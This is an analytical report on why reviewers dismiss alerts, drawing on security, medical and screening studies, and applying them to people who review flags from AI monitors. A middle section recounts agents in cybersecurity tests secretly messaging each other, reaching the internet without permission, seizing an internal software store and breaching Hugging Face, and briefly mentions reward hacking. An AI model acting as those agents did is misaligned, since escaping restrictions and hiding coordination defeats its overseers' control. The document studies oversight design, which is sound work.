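Analysts also trusted some alarms much more than others. They had "high respect" for alarms that combined evidence from several sources, and they valued rules they had written for their own network. They distrusted tools that gave no reason for an alarm. This fits the view that people heed warnings they find credible, although interviews show only what analysts say they do.

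Accountability sometimes made analysts overly cautious, whereas browser users often ignore warnings. Analysts who monitored networks for outside customers tended to report too many alarms because they feared fines or looking incompetent if they missed something. Reporting an alarm protects the analyst but may only leave someone else to decide whether to act. Before the theft of customers' card data from the retailer Target in 2013, a security team in Bangalore saw an alarm about the attackers' software and sent it to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action.

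### Tests of analysts' decisions

If the cry-wolf effect applies here, people who see more false alarms should start to dismiss alarms by default. In the *Cry Wolf* experiment (Roden and Layman, 2020), 51 people each judged 50 alarms about "impossible travel", such as logins from London and Moscow half an hour apart. An attacker may have stolen the password, or the user may be using software that hides their location. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. Participants had a written guide to judging the alarms, five worked examples and no time limit.

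The two groups were about equally accurate, averaging 75% and 76%. This suggests that people who saw mostly false alarms weren't dismissing alarms by default, since dismissing all 50 would have been right 86% of the time. At 76% accuracy, they made about 12 mistakes. Only seven of their alarms were true, so at least five of those mistakes must have been false alarms that they reported as real.

In a thesis on the experiment, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (2019), Roden went further and suggested that analysts become comfortable with many false alarms because false alarms show them what normal activity looks like. Roden drew on past work as a security analyst as well as the results. But the median participant took only 15.6 minutes to judge all 50 alarms, so the experiment can't show how months of false alarms would affect analysts.

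Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested 12 full-time analysts on six alarms that their own centre had received weeks earlier. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes. Two of the alarms came from real threats: a computer that had tried to contact a server controlling malicious software, and a malicious script.

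The analysts made the right decision in 60 of 72 cases, or 83%. They called a real threat harmless four times and a harmless alarm real five times, and left three cases blank. Leaving out the blanks, they wrongly dismissed 17% of the real threats, whereas Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. Although the tasks were very different and the analysts knew they were being tested on how they handled alarms, the gap is large enough to suggest that people do much better when judging alerts is their main task.

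Only 22 of the analysts' 60 correct decisions came with a correct explanation. When an alarm came from the company's own security scanner, all 12 analysts got it right and eight explained why, mostly by looking up the scanner in a database of the company's equipment. When it came from software developers' ordinary traffic, 11 got it right but only one could explain it. Some said the activity just felt normal.

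Neither experience nor confidence predicted which analysts gave good explanations. Those who did tended to compare several sources of information, while one of the weakest performers finished in 18 minutes without looking at the details of the alarms. Many analysts complained that information was missing, but almost all of it was available in their tools. Better tools therefore help only if people can find what they need in the time they have.

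### Public-health data reviewers

Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, collects data on cases, hospital admissions and deaths, and employs reviewers to look for outbreaks and errors. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the group tried statistical alerts, the system produced tens of thousands a day. Three reviewers working eight hours each would have about four seconds per alert to get through 20,000.

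The reviewers gave up on the alerts and went back to inspecting the data by hand, choosing where to look based on intuition or the news. They missed important events, especially in smaller regions. They also got tired from clicking through many charts to find the source of a single problem.

These reviewers still cared about outbreaks but had stopped using the alerts to find them. Joshi and colleagues give a reason that has no close equivalent in the browser studies. When a day's alerts were uninteresting, reviewers couldn't tell whether nothing was happening or someone had set the threshold badly, so they couldn't learn much from a dull alert and had no good way to decide whether to keep reading. They were free to stop, since nobody required them to spend a fixed amount of time on the system.

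The example comes from a handful of people at one organisation, and Joshi and colleagues gave it while explaining why they had built a replacement, but it shows how a conscientious reviewer can abandon an alert queue. A team reviewing an AI company's agents could do the same. If its members lost faith in the monitor, they might look up transcripts from agents that colleagues had complained about, and never look at an agent that hid its misbehaviour well.

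### Patterns that recur in trained staff

| Pattern among browser users | Doctors interrupted by alerts | Staff whose job is to review alerts |
|---|---|---|
| They override most warnings of some kinds | Yes, often more than 90% | Yes, but most alerts need no action |
| They dismiss many warnings within seconds | Yes | Some skim or suppress alerts in bulk, but most analysts judged test cases well |
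| They respond less as warnings repeat | Sometimes; studies disagree | Not established |
| They trust some warnings more than others | Yes, though severity made little difference for allergy alerts | Yes, especially alarms that combine several sources |
| Skilled people aren't reliably more careful | Yes | Probably; experience didn't predict better explanations |
| Their mistakes mostly let the risky action go ahead | Often | Not consistently; some report too much |

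Doctors behave much like browser users despite their training, while security analysts differ from browser users in several ways. A person's role therefore seems to matter more than their expertise. The comparison is imperfect because analysts also have different tools and alerts, and the tests of their decisions were short. But the conclusion fits the evidence from air traffic controllers, who are also on duty to watch for danger. The alerts they left unanswered mostly seemed to need no response.

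Trained staff behave more like browser users when a queue is too long to work through. Analysts suppress alerts and public-health reviewers abandon them, but mostly because they are choosing how to use limited time. An AI company could therefore have attentive reviewers and still have many unread flags.

### How AI flags differ

A drug-safety alert is usually a sentence or two about a patient the doctor already knows. A reviewer of AI flags may have to read a long transcript of an unfamiliar agent's work, so a correct dismissal in two seconds is much less likely than it was for the catheter alert. Reviewers also have more chances to overlook the evidence, as Moosmann's analysts did even with familiar tools.

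Intent is also harder to judge. The analysts could look up whether a suspicious computer was the company's own scanner, but no database lists everything an agent's user meant to allow. Suppose a monitor flags an agent for using a password it found in a file. If the user had put the password there for the agent, the flag is a benign trigger. If the agent went looking for the password after being refused access, the same action is misconduct. The reviewer may have to ask the user, who might not have thought about whether to allow it.

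Reviewers of AI flags also have few confirmed cases to learn from. By March 2026, OpenAI's reviewers had gone five months without a real case of the highest severity. By contrast, security analysts can study published accounts of real attacks, and Roden and Layman's participants had five examples with the answers explained.

Reviewers could still learn what ordinary behaviour looks like, as Roden suggests analysts do, but this knowledge may not last. One of Alahmadi's interviewees described a team that investigated a large amount of strange network traffic and found that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling anyone. Whenever a company updates its agents, its reviewers may have to relearn what is normal, and until they do, the fact that something "feels normal" will be a poor reason to close a flag.

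## Why reviewers read a flag and still dismiss it

Research on security warnings mostly concerns people who click past a warning within seconds, although some users examine an alert and explain it away because they know the website. An assigned reviewer may open a flag, investigate it, work out roughly what happened and still wrongly let the activity continue. Closer attention would not necessarily prevent this. Dismissing a flag after review can also be correct, since part of a reviewer's job is to catch the monitor's mistakes.

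### OpenAI's alerts from May to July 2026

The best-documented example comes from the weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. The agents were taking cybersecurity tests, mainly ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI describes what staff saw and did before and after the intrusion in its August technical report.

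| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI doesn't say |
| 27 June | An alert about port sweeps, in which a program checks which services on a network respond | Investigated, traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert after agents had overloaded an internal software store, then signs that they had taken control of it | Took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; the tests resumed on 7 July |
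| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity involving the store's credentials | Investigated, stopped the ExploitGym runs and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

These alerts came from ordinary security tools, not from a language model reading transcripts. But the people who received them had much the same job as a reviewer of an AI monitor's flags, because they had to decide whether an agent's suspicious activity should stop.

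The decision on 27 June is the clearest case of dismissal after review. The alert was correct, and the responders worked out that agents were using the software store to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network, but they let the activity continue.

It's harder to say what happened in late May. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, says the team decided not to interfere, halt the work or tell anyone senior. But OpenAI reports only what the team saw, so the team may instead have told someone who did nothing.

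Staff acted on the 5 July alert but dealt with only part of the problem. Rebuilding the store happened to erase the agents' messages, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company thought it had fixed the fault. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

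OpenAI did not suspect its own agents at first, even after it heard about the break-in. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Staff made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that this was about a week after the intrusion.

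### An innocent explanation

ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so someone who traces port sweeps to an ExploitGym run has found what looks like an innocent explanation, which Alahmadi's analysts would call a benign trigger. OpenAI hasn't published the responders' reasons, but they probably saw the sweeps this way.

Suspicious activity is much weaker evidence that a run is out of control when the task is a hacking test. Suppose one run in 100 is out of control and 90% of those runs produce port sweeps. If 1% of ordinary runs also produce them, a run with port sweeps has a 48% chance of being out of control. If 30% of ordinary runs do, because the task is hacking, the chance is about 3%.

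The responders should have given the message board more weight. A hacking test might well lead an agent to probe a network, but agents in separate runs had no reason to contact each other. The responders correctly identified which test the activity came from, but that didn't establish that the test allowed it.

Stopping a run can make sense even when the run is probably harmless. As with the decision to examine a flag, a small chance of great harm can justify the cost. If a pause costs $100,000 and would prevent $10 million of harm from a run that is out of control, it is worth pausing once the chance that the run is out of control exceeds 1%. At 3%, a responder who called the run harmless would be right 97% of the time but should still stop it. A reviewer can therefore be right that a flagged run is probably harmless and still be wrong to dismiss the flag.

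This also matters for OpenAI's newer 30-minute rule, under which staff may let the activity continue only if they can show that the alert is false. The 27 June alert was true but seemed to have an acceptable cause. If responders count such an alert as a false positive, they could let the run continue under the rule.

### Who could stop the run, and who knew what

The on-call staff "advised" that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI doesn't say whom they advised or whether they could have stopped it themselves. The company now plans to specify which teams must take part in such a response, who can pause the work and who can approve a restart. The plan suggests people were unsure of this in June, though a company might promise the same after almost any incident.

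There may also have been pressure to keep going. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed executives months earlier to say OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. According to the Times, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Nothing published so far shows that the release schedule influenced the responders on 27 June.

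Poor communication is easier to establish. One team had seen an agent use the message board in late May, and the responders found it again on 27 June. But the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or realise how important the agents' communication was. They saw an attack on one piece of software, which they could repair. Someone who knew about all three events would have seen that agents had been getting round their restrictions for nearly six weeks, and might have kept the tests off until somebody knew why.

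The Times report qualifies this account, because it means some executives had heard a general warning about monitoring. But the people repairing the software store would not have learned from that warning that the store's users were talking to each other.

Habituation describes this poorly. The responders took in enough of the 27 June alert to find its source and the message board, and habituated responders would have taken in less. Staff also reacted more strongly to the later alerts, though the signs of trouble were much more obvious by then.

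The normalisation of deviance, which Brandwine blamed for careless approvals, fits better. OpenAI says that reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating, is common in training and testing. Responders who had often seen agents cheat harmlessly might have thought a message board was another such case. But this is speculation too, since OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts they had handled.

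### Hindsight

People still discuss the decision of 27 June because a disaster followed it. Nobody writes a technical report about an alert that responders investigated and correctly judged harmless. The case therefore shows that dismissing an alert after review can go badly wrong, but not how often it does.

The missing number makes a large difference. Suppose responders had let runs continue after 200 similar alerts, and only this one ended badly. The chance of disaster would be about 0.5%, below the example's 1% threshold, so letting the runs continue would have been reasonable on average. If there had been only 20 such alerts, the chance would be 5%, and responders should have been stopping runs all along.

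Stopping the run might not have prevented the intrusion, either. It would probably have cut short the agents' control of the software store, which they kept until early July. But the agents that later reached Hugging Face got out a different way, after the rebuild.

There is also no independent account of what staff were thinking. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to study only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the decisions in May and June were outside their scope. Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's own report gives almost none of its employees' reasoning.

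OpenAI could run a fairer test by giving the evidence from 27 June to experienced responders who don't know the case, mixed in with similar alerts that turned out to be harmless. If most of them would have stopped the June run but few of the others, the original decision was poor. If they couldn't tell the June run from the others, the original responders probably did as well as anyone could with the evidence they had.

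### A flagged account before a shooting

OpenAI staff had also reviewed a quite different kind of flag the year before. In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI's automated system had detected the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained that OpenAI had seen no "credible and imminent planning".

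About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert the police about the flagged ChatGPT logs, and management decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, says some of the employees urged the company to contact the police.

In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, Bond (2026) reports that people who were present at the school shooting are suing OpenAI. They allege that its investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part and says the investigators don't report to that team. If the plaintiffs are right, the reviewers judged the flag correctly but lacked the authority to act on it. If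 OpenAI is right, the problem was more likely the standard that staff applied. Neither version suggests that the reviewers had stopped paying attention.

OpenAI has since changed its criteria to allow for someone being about to commit violence without having told ChatGPT the target, method or time. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account to the police under the new criteria. A different rule would therefore have reversed the decision without anyone reading the conversations more carefully. But O'Leary was writing to a government that had threatened regulation, and everyone involved knew by then what the user had gone on to do.

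It's also uncertain what the police would have done with a referral eight months before the shooting. British Columbia, which is also suing OpenAI, argues that one phone call to the police could have prevented the shooting, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026). The ban wasn't enough, because the user opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooting.

A lower standard would lead to more reports about people who pose no danger. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that people discuss violence with ChatGPT for many reasons, including fiction, history and fear. If one in 1,000 flagged users intended an attack, referring them all would send the police to 999 others for each attacker. Geist's *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) argues that AI companies should be more open about their decisions instead of reporting more users.

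Pausing an AI agent usually does much less harm than reporting an innocent person to the police, so reviewers should be more willing to act on a doubtful flag about an agent. "Credible and imminent" would be far too strict a standard for stopping a test run.

### Reviewers who corrected a faulty score

People who examine a case for themselves can also correct an automated system's mistakes. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to score the risk to the children from 1 to 20. It also marks some high-risk calls for mandatory investigation, which staff can turn down only with a supervisor's approval.

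Because of a technical fault, the tool sometimes showed the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

| Calls | Share that staff sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| All calls that the tool labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Calls that it labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Calls with a displayed score of 11–15 that was too low | almost 60% |
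| Other calls with a displayed score of 11–15 | about 30% |

The staff were therefore less likely to follow the tool when it was wrong. They still paid attention to it, because after it was introduced they investigated 71% of the highest-risk calls, up from 58%, while the overall share of calls they investigated stayed at about 45%.

Some evidence suggests that the staff's corrections were good. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11–15, more than half led to services for the family when the score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. Nobody visited the families whose calls staff turned down, so any mistakes in those decisions are unknown.

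The staff may not have realised that any particular score was wrong. They had the caller's account and the original records, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Someone who forms an independent opinion will disagree with a wrong score more often than with a right one, even without noticing the error. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have found the fault if the tool had shown the information behind its scores. The staff therefore seem to have corrected many individual cases without discovering what was wrong with the tool, much as OpenAI's staff dealt with separate alerts without seeing the pattern.

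They were also better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Except at the very highest scores, they were about as likely to investigate a call whose score was too high as one whose score was right. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study that found the opposite tendency among judges in Maryland. For violent offences, the judges tended to accept sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly lenient but discount those that were mistakenly harsh.

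The child-welfare staff had two advantages that reviewers of AI flags may lack. The caller's account gave them evidence that the tool hadn't used, whereas a reviewer and an AI monitor may both be reading the same transcript, so whatever misled the monitor could also mislead the reviewer. The staff also saw every call, including those with low scores. A reviewer sees only what the monitor flags, so only the results for scores that were too high apply directly. Even among calls with those scores, the staff sent 57% of the wrongly labelled ones for investigation, though what the caller said may have justified some of those investigations.

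## Which remedies work, and what that says about the cause

Trials of remedies are also evidence about why people ignore alerts, because each explanation implies a different remedy. If people ignore alerts because the alerts all look the same, a new design should help even if most alerts are still false, but it should do little if false alarms are the cause.

| View | Recommended change | Expected result for flag reviewers |
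|---|---|---|
| Repetition dulls attention | Vary how flags look, or make reviewers do something with the key text before they close one | They catch more true flags, and the advantage grows as they see more flags |
| People heed credible, well-designed alerts | Put the reason for suspicion and the likely consequence in the flag's main text | They tell true flags from false ones better from the first day |
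| First impressions decide | Hide the agent's record and its own account of its work; tune a new monitor before reviewers see its flags | They stop explaining away flags about agents they trust |
| False alarms and rarity decide | Send fewer false flags, and plant some known true ones | They skip fewer flags and miss fewer true ones, though planting may make them report more harmless cases |

No published trial seems to have tested these changes on people whose job is to review flags from AI monitors. The evidence comes from computer users, hospital staff, airport screeners and one simulation.

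### Making people use the key text

A warning can block the risky choice until the user has interacted with its most important text. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested this in *Your Attention Please* (2013) on people who thought they were reviewing online games. One game's website appeared to ask them to install software from Microsoft. For about half of them, the installation window gave the publisher's name as "Miicr0s0ft".

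With an ordinary window, 61% of people installed the software when the publisher's name was given as "Miicr0s0ft", and 63% did when the name was right. When people had to retype the name first, 32% installed it with the false name and 60% with the right one. Retyping therefore helped people tell the two names apart, and didn't just discourage them from installing anything.

Some people noticed the false name and went ahead anyway. Of the 31 who installed the software after retyping "Miicr0s0ft", 23 could later pick that name out of a list. In pilot tests, people who noticed the name but still installed the software often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. Forcing people to look at a warning doesn't prevent this kind of mistake, which is closer to the decision by OpenAI's staff to let a run continue after tracing its port sweeps.

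The researchers tested whether the designs still worked after repetition, using the experiment already described, in which only 14% of people noticed at once that the contents of a repeated window had changed. For two and a half minutes, one line in the window counted the windows so far, and then it told people how to finish early. Of those who had to swipe the mouse across the line before continuing, 58% followed the instruction the first time it appeared, as did 74% of those who had to retype the line.

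Everyone in that experiment had already seen many windows, so it couldn't show how much repetition had reduced their attention. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues added groups who had seen only a few. Busse, Fahl and colleagues repeated part of that experiment in *Replication* (2019). The table gives the share of people in each study who followed the instruction the first time.

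| Windows seen before the change | 2014, ordinary | 2014, swipe | 2019, ordinary | 2019, swipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 58% | 28% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 58% | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 55% | 15% | 37% |

In the 2014 study, the benefit of swiping lasted through 20 windows, and so did the benefit of retyping. In the 2019 study, the benefit only partly lasted, as the share of people who noticed the change fell from 55% to 37%, still more than twice the share with the ordinary window. In each study, people spent only a few minutes on the task, so we can't tell from either what would happen over weeks of work.

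The two studies also point to different causes. If habituation is the problem, swiping should help more as people see more windows. Its advantage did grow in the 2014 study, from about 10 percentage points after one window to 34 after 20. In the 2019 study, the advantage was already 27 points after one window, and it was 22 after 20. Swiping there mostly corrected a problem that was present from the start, which looks more like a weakness in the ordinary design. With only about 100 people in each group, however, any of these gaps could easily be off by ten points.

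Busse and colleagues then paid participants a small bonus each time they opened a message signed by the University of Bonn, and took away the whole bonus if they opened one from an unknown signer. Their rate of wrong openings was 12 to 14 points lower than that of people with no bonus at stake. People who had first seen 20 harmless messages did 16 points worse than those who had seen one, and swiping removed nearly all of that difference. But bad messages were also much rarer for the group that saw 20 harmless ones, about one in 20 instead of one in two, so the 16 points could come from rarity as easily as from repetition.

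The bonus of a few cents made people more careful, which counts against the view that habituation is involuntary. The result also gives some hope that reviewers will be careful with flags, since they have more at stake than the participants in most warning studies.

Swiping takes little time once people have learned it. It added three or four seconds per window, which would come to about 11 hours across the 10,089 flags in the earlier example, compared with 3,360 hours to read the transcripts. The harder problem is deciding what to make reviewers swipe or retype. The designer of an installation window knows that the publisher's name matters, but in an agent's transcript the monitor would have to select the line. If it selected the wrong one, it would direct the reviewer's attention away from the line that matters.

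These designs countered the effects of repetition better than warnings that only change their appearance, which slowed the decline among students with phones but didn't stop it. But the tests of forced attention used online workers, and nobody appears to have tried it on trained staff who review alerts.

### Remembering past decisions

A browser can also stop repeating a warning the user has already overridden. Weinberger and Felt randomly assigned Chrome users to one of six rules for how long the browser stored an override, then analysed 1,614,542 certificate warnings. They measured adherence and "regret", defined as how often users who had overridden a warning turned back when it reappeared after the override expired.

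| How long Chrome remembered an override | Adherence | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Until the browser closed | 56% | 16% |
| One day | 63% | 16% |
| Three days | 67% | 17% |
| One week | 70% | 21% |
| One month | 74% | 26% |
| Three months | 75% | 26% |

(The range of 56% to 70% in the paper's introduction leaves out the two longest periods.) Weinberger and Felt decided to accept a rise in regret of up to five points, so they chose one week. After Google released the change, adherence among ordinary users was 72% and regret was 18%.

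The 19-point range in adherence is nearly as large as the gain from Chrome's redesign, but adherence could have risen this much without any change in how people responded. The rise therefore doesn't by itself show that users trusted the warning more once it stopped repeating. Suppose users see 100 warnings under the shortest rule, heed 56 and override 44. If a longer memory eliminated 25 of the 44 overridden warnings and users treated the rest exactly as before, adherence would be 56 out of 75, or 75%.

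The published rates combine new and repeated warnings. A better test of the cry-wolf effect would count only warnings about sites where the user had never overridden a warning. If users whose browsers remembered overrides for longer heeded more of these, that would show they had become more willing to believe a new warning.

Remembering a reviewer's decision would save time even if it only removed repeated flags. It would suit a monitor that keeps flagging the same harmless script, and a time limit would stop one bad decision from suppressing that flag permanently. A monitor could also discard the decision when the agent gets a new model, new instructions or wider access, much as Chrome drops an override once the site presents a valid certificate.

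This remedy has had a very large trial on browser users. Hospitals would be a natural place to try it on trained staff, since the clinicians in Ancker's study overrode most reminders that repeated ones they had already overridden.

### Cutting hospital alerts

Several hospitals have reduced their alerts and measured the effect. In January 2014, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore stopped showing alerts about drug interactions of intermediate severity but kept alerts about severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after it. The share of drug orders that set off any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Staff accepted 5.3% of alerts before the change and 7.4% after it.

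Among orders with only one alert, acceptance of interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9%, but staff may not have been paying more attention. If they had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, the combined rate before the change would have been 2.1%. The hospital's records from that period didn't distinguish the two kinds, so the researchers couldn't rule this out.

The other alerts are a better test, because the hospital hadn't changed them. Staff accepted 7.7% of alerts about duplicate drugs both before and after the change, and their acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. All these alerts had appeared in the same window, in the same font and color, so habituation to one kind should have spread to the others, then faded when most of the interaction alerts disappeared. Distrust caused by false alarms might have done the same. Neither seems to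 have faded, though perhaps the hospital hadn't removed enough alerts. Alerts still appeared on 16 of every 100 drugs ordered, down from 26.

Earlier attempts had mixed results too. Two studies that the paper reviews found no change in the share of alerts that clinicians accepted.

The best evidence in favour of cutting alerts comes from a trial in which nine Dutch intensive-care units switched, in random order, to a system that showed alerts only for high-risk drug combinations. Staff gave 12% fewer of these combinations after the switch, adjusted for differences between patients. The trial measured what patients received, which matters more than what doctors clicked. But four of the nine units had no interaction alerts before the trial, so for them the switch added alerts. The trial therefore shows that a short list of relevant alerts can help patients, but not how much of the benefit came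 from removing the others.

Some hospitals keep the less serious alerts but make them look different from the serious ones. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* reports 2004 data from two hospitals, in which doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts where the system sorted alerts by severity and 34% where it didn't. A rate of exactly 100% suggests that the system may have left doctors no way to refuse, in which case it is little evidence of how much attention they paid.

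An alert can also be rated severe without being accurate. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, doctors at one hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts that the system classed as very severe. Nearly half of the alerts concerned one pair of blood thinners. Pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of those, which suggests that most had been reasonable. Doctors accepted 79.2% of the recommended changes.

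The same doctors ignored most of the software's warnings and followed most of the pharmacists' advice. Habituation to drug warnings can't easily explain this unless a pharmacist's message felt different from a warning, which it may well have. The credibility explanation fits better, because the pharmacists had looked at the patient's case and rarely spoke up. An AI company has a similar arrangement when a second monitor investigates flags before a person sees them.

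These trials cover trained staff, but doctors prescribing drugs are busy with a task other than reviewing alerts. Cutting false flags might help more when a company assigns people to review them, because those reviewers could spend the time saved on the remaining cases.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

Sending fewer cases to people leaves the rest unchecked. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) used a simulation to study when the benefits outweigh this drawback.

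Turan took 125 actions that a coding agent might propose and labelled 83 of them as needing approval or outright refusal. An automated guard, made up of fixed rules and a language model, gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold went ahead, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer. If *n* is the number of cases the reviewer has seen and *C* is their capacity, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

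*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 cases. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points per case until it reaches 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that went ahead at that share | Dangerous actions that went ahead when the reviewer saw everything |
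|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety first rises as the guard sends more actions, because the reviewer catches dangerous ones that would otherwise go ahead. It then falls, because the extra actions are mostly harmless and take up reviews that the reviewer does while still fresh. For example, suppose 20 of the guard's 40 riskiest actions are dangerous, and only two of the next 40 are. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would catch about 19 dangerous actions if shown only the riskiest 40 in random order, but about 14 if shown all 80 mixed together.

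Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not measure it on people. The fall in safety follows largely from that assumption, as Turan says, so the simulation shows what would happen if reviewers tired in this way but isn't evidence that they do.

Several of the other assumptions matter too:

- The reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session.
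- Only the number of cases affects performance. Breaks, better evidence and more accurate flags make no difference.
- One person decided which actions were dangerous, and all the results use the same small set of deliberately difficult cases.

The result also depends on the guard ranking actions reasonably well. If its scores were random, each additional case would be as likely to be dangerous as any other. Even a tired reviewer would catch a fifth of the dangerous ones, so sending the reviewer everything would be safest.

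The order of the queue matters for the same reason. If the reviewer always saw the riskiest actions first, the less risky ones that came later couldn't reduce the number already caught. A company can sort flags this way when they wait in a queue, but it can't sort permission prompts, because the agent stops and waits at each one. The argument for sending people fewer cases is therefore stronger for prompts than for flags that aren't urgent.

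A company could replace the assumption with a measurement by planting true flags and counting how many its reviewers catch at each point in their shifts.

### Planting known cases

Airport screening software routinely adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. If the screener reports the threat, the software displays a message that it was artificial, and the screener checks the image again without the added picture. If the screener lets the bag through, the software reports the miss. Supervisors can use the results to see which threats screeners overlook.

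The planted images also make threats more common. According to the research on rare targets, this should reduce misses, mainly because people who find threats more often need less evidence before they report one. For the same reason, it should increase false alarms. The airport screeners did better on a set of bags with many weapons and stayed better on the next set, which is some evidence that the benefit lasts for a while after threats become rare again. Reviewers who raised more false alarms would stop more harmless agents, but this is often worth accepting in order to miss fewer threats.

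To plant a monitor flag, the company in the earlier example would insert a bad action into a record of ordinary agent work and put the case in the queue with the monitor's usual explanation. To raise the share of bad cases from 0.9% to 10%, it would have to add about 1,021 planted flags to its 10,089. At 20 minutes and $30 each, the planted flags would take 340 hours and cost about $31,000. If the miss rate fell from 31% to 19%, the difference Fleck and Mitroff found between their rarest targets and those that appeared 10% of the time, reviewers would catch about 11 more of the 90 true flags. At $10,000 each, those catches would be worth about $110,000, less the cost of the extra false alarms.

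Measurement takes far fewer. If reviewers missed 30 of 100 planted cases, the company could be fairly confident that the true miss rate for such cases was between about 21% and 39%. It could also compare the four explanations by varying where the planted cases appeared:

- early or late in a shift
- after a run of true flags or a run of false ones
- on an agent with a good record or a bad one
- with the evidence in the main text or behind a link

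Planted cases have to look real. If reviewers could recognise them from an odd file name or an unusually tidy transcript, they might catch every planted case and still miss the real ones. But even if the plants were realistic, with 1,021 of them and only 90 real cases, a reviewer who found an agent stealing data would know that it was probably a test. OpenAI's staff already face some of this uncertainty, because many of the alerts in its March figures came from colleagues who had provoked bad behaviour on purpose. Reviewers would have to treat every case as real until the system labelled it as planted, and the label would have to appear before they shut down anything important.

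Feedback after a miss may help, though perhaps not by much. In Busse's bonus experiment, people who lost more money on their first mistake were slightly more careful afterwards (a correlation of 0.13).

The technique is well established among trained screeners. Anthropic's vendor used a version of it on users, but only to measure how many noticed the dangerous command. Flag reviewers are an obvious group to try it on next.

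### Describing the consequence

A clearer flag could help reviewers even if they are already attentive. The consequence display that Hossain and colleagues tested quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact action awaiting approval and how earlier steps led to it. In the invoice example, it shows that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor. It doesn't include a verdict on whether this breaks the restriction. Each statement links to the recorded events behind it.

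People who saw this display approved somewhat fewer unsafe actions than people who saw a full log of the same facts, although chance could explain the gap. They also answered more questions about the action correctly (82% versus 77%). They approved slightly fewer harmless actions too, so a little of the improvement may come from general caution.

The display seemed to help most in long tasks. When the agent had taken 12 steps, people approved 13 of 60 unsafe actions with the display and 20 of 60 with the log. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, the display made no difference, and people in each group approved 7 of 30. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files.

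If this improvement is real, the credibility and design explanation accounts for it best. Repetition and false alarms can't account for a difference between the displays, because the volunteers made only 12 decisions and, in every group, half of the actions were unsafe and the facts were the same. The experiment provides weaker evidence about first impressions. The display should make it harder for a persuasive agent to mislead anyone, because it relies on recorded events and ignores the agent's description of its own work, but the log drew on the same record.

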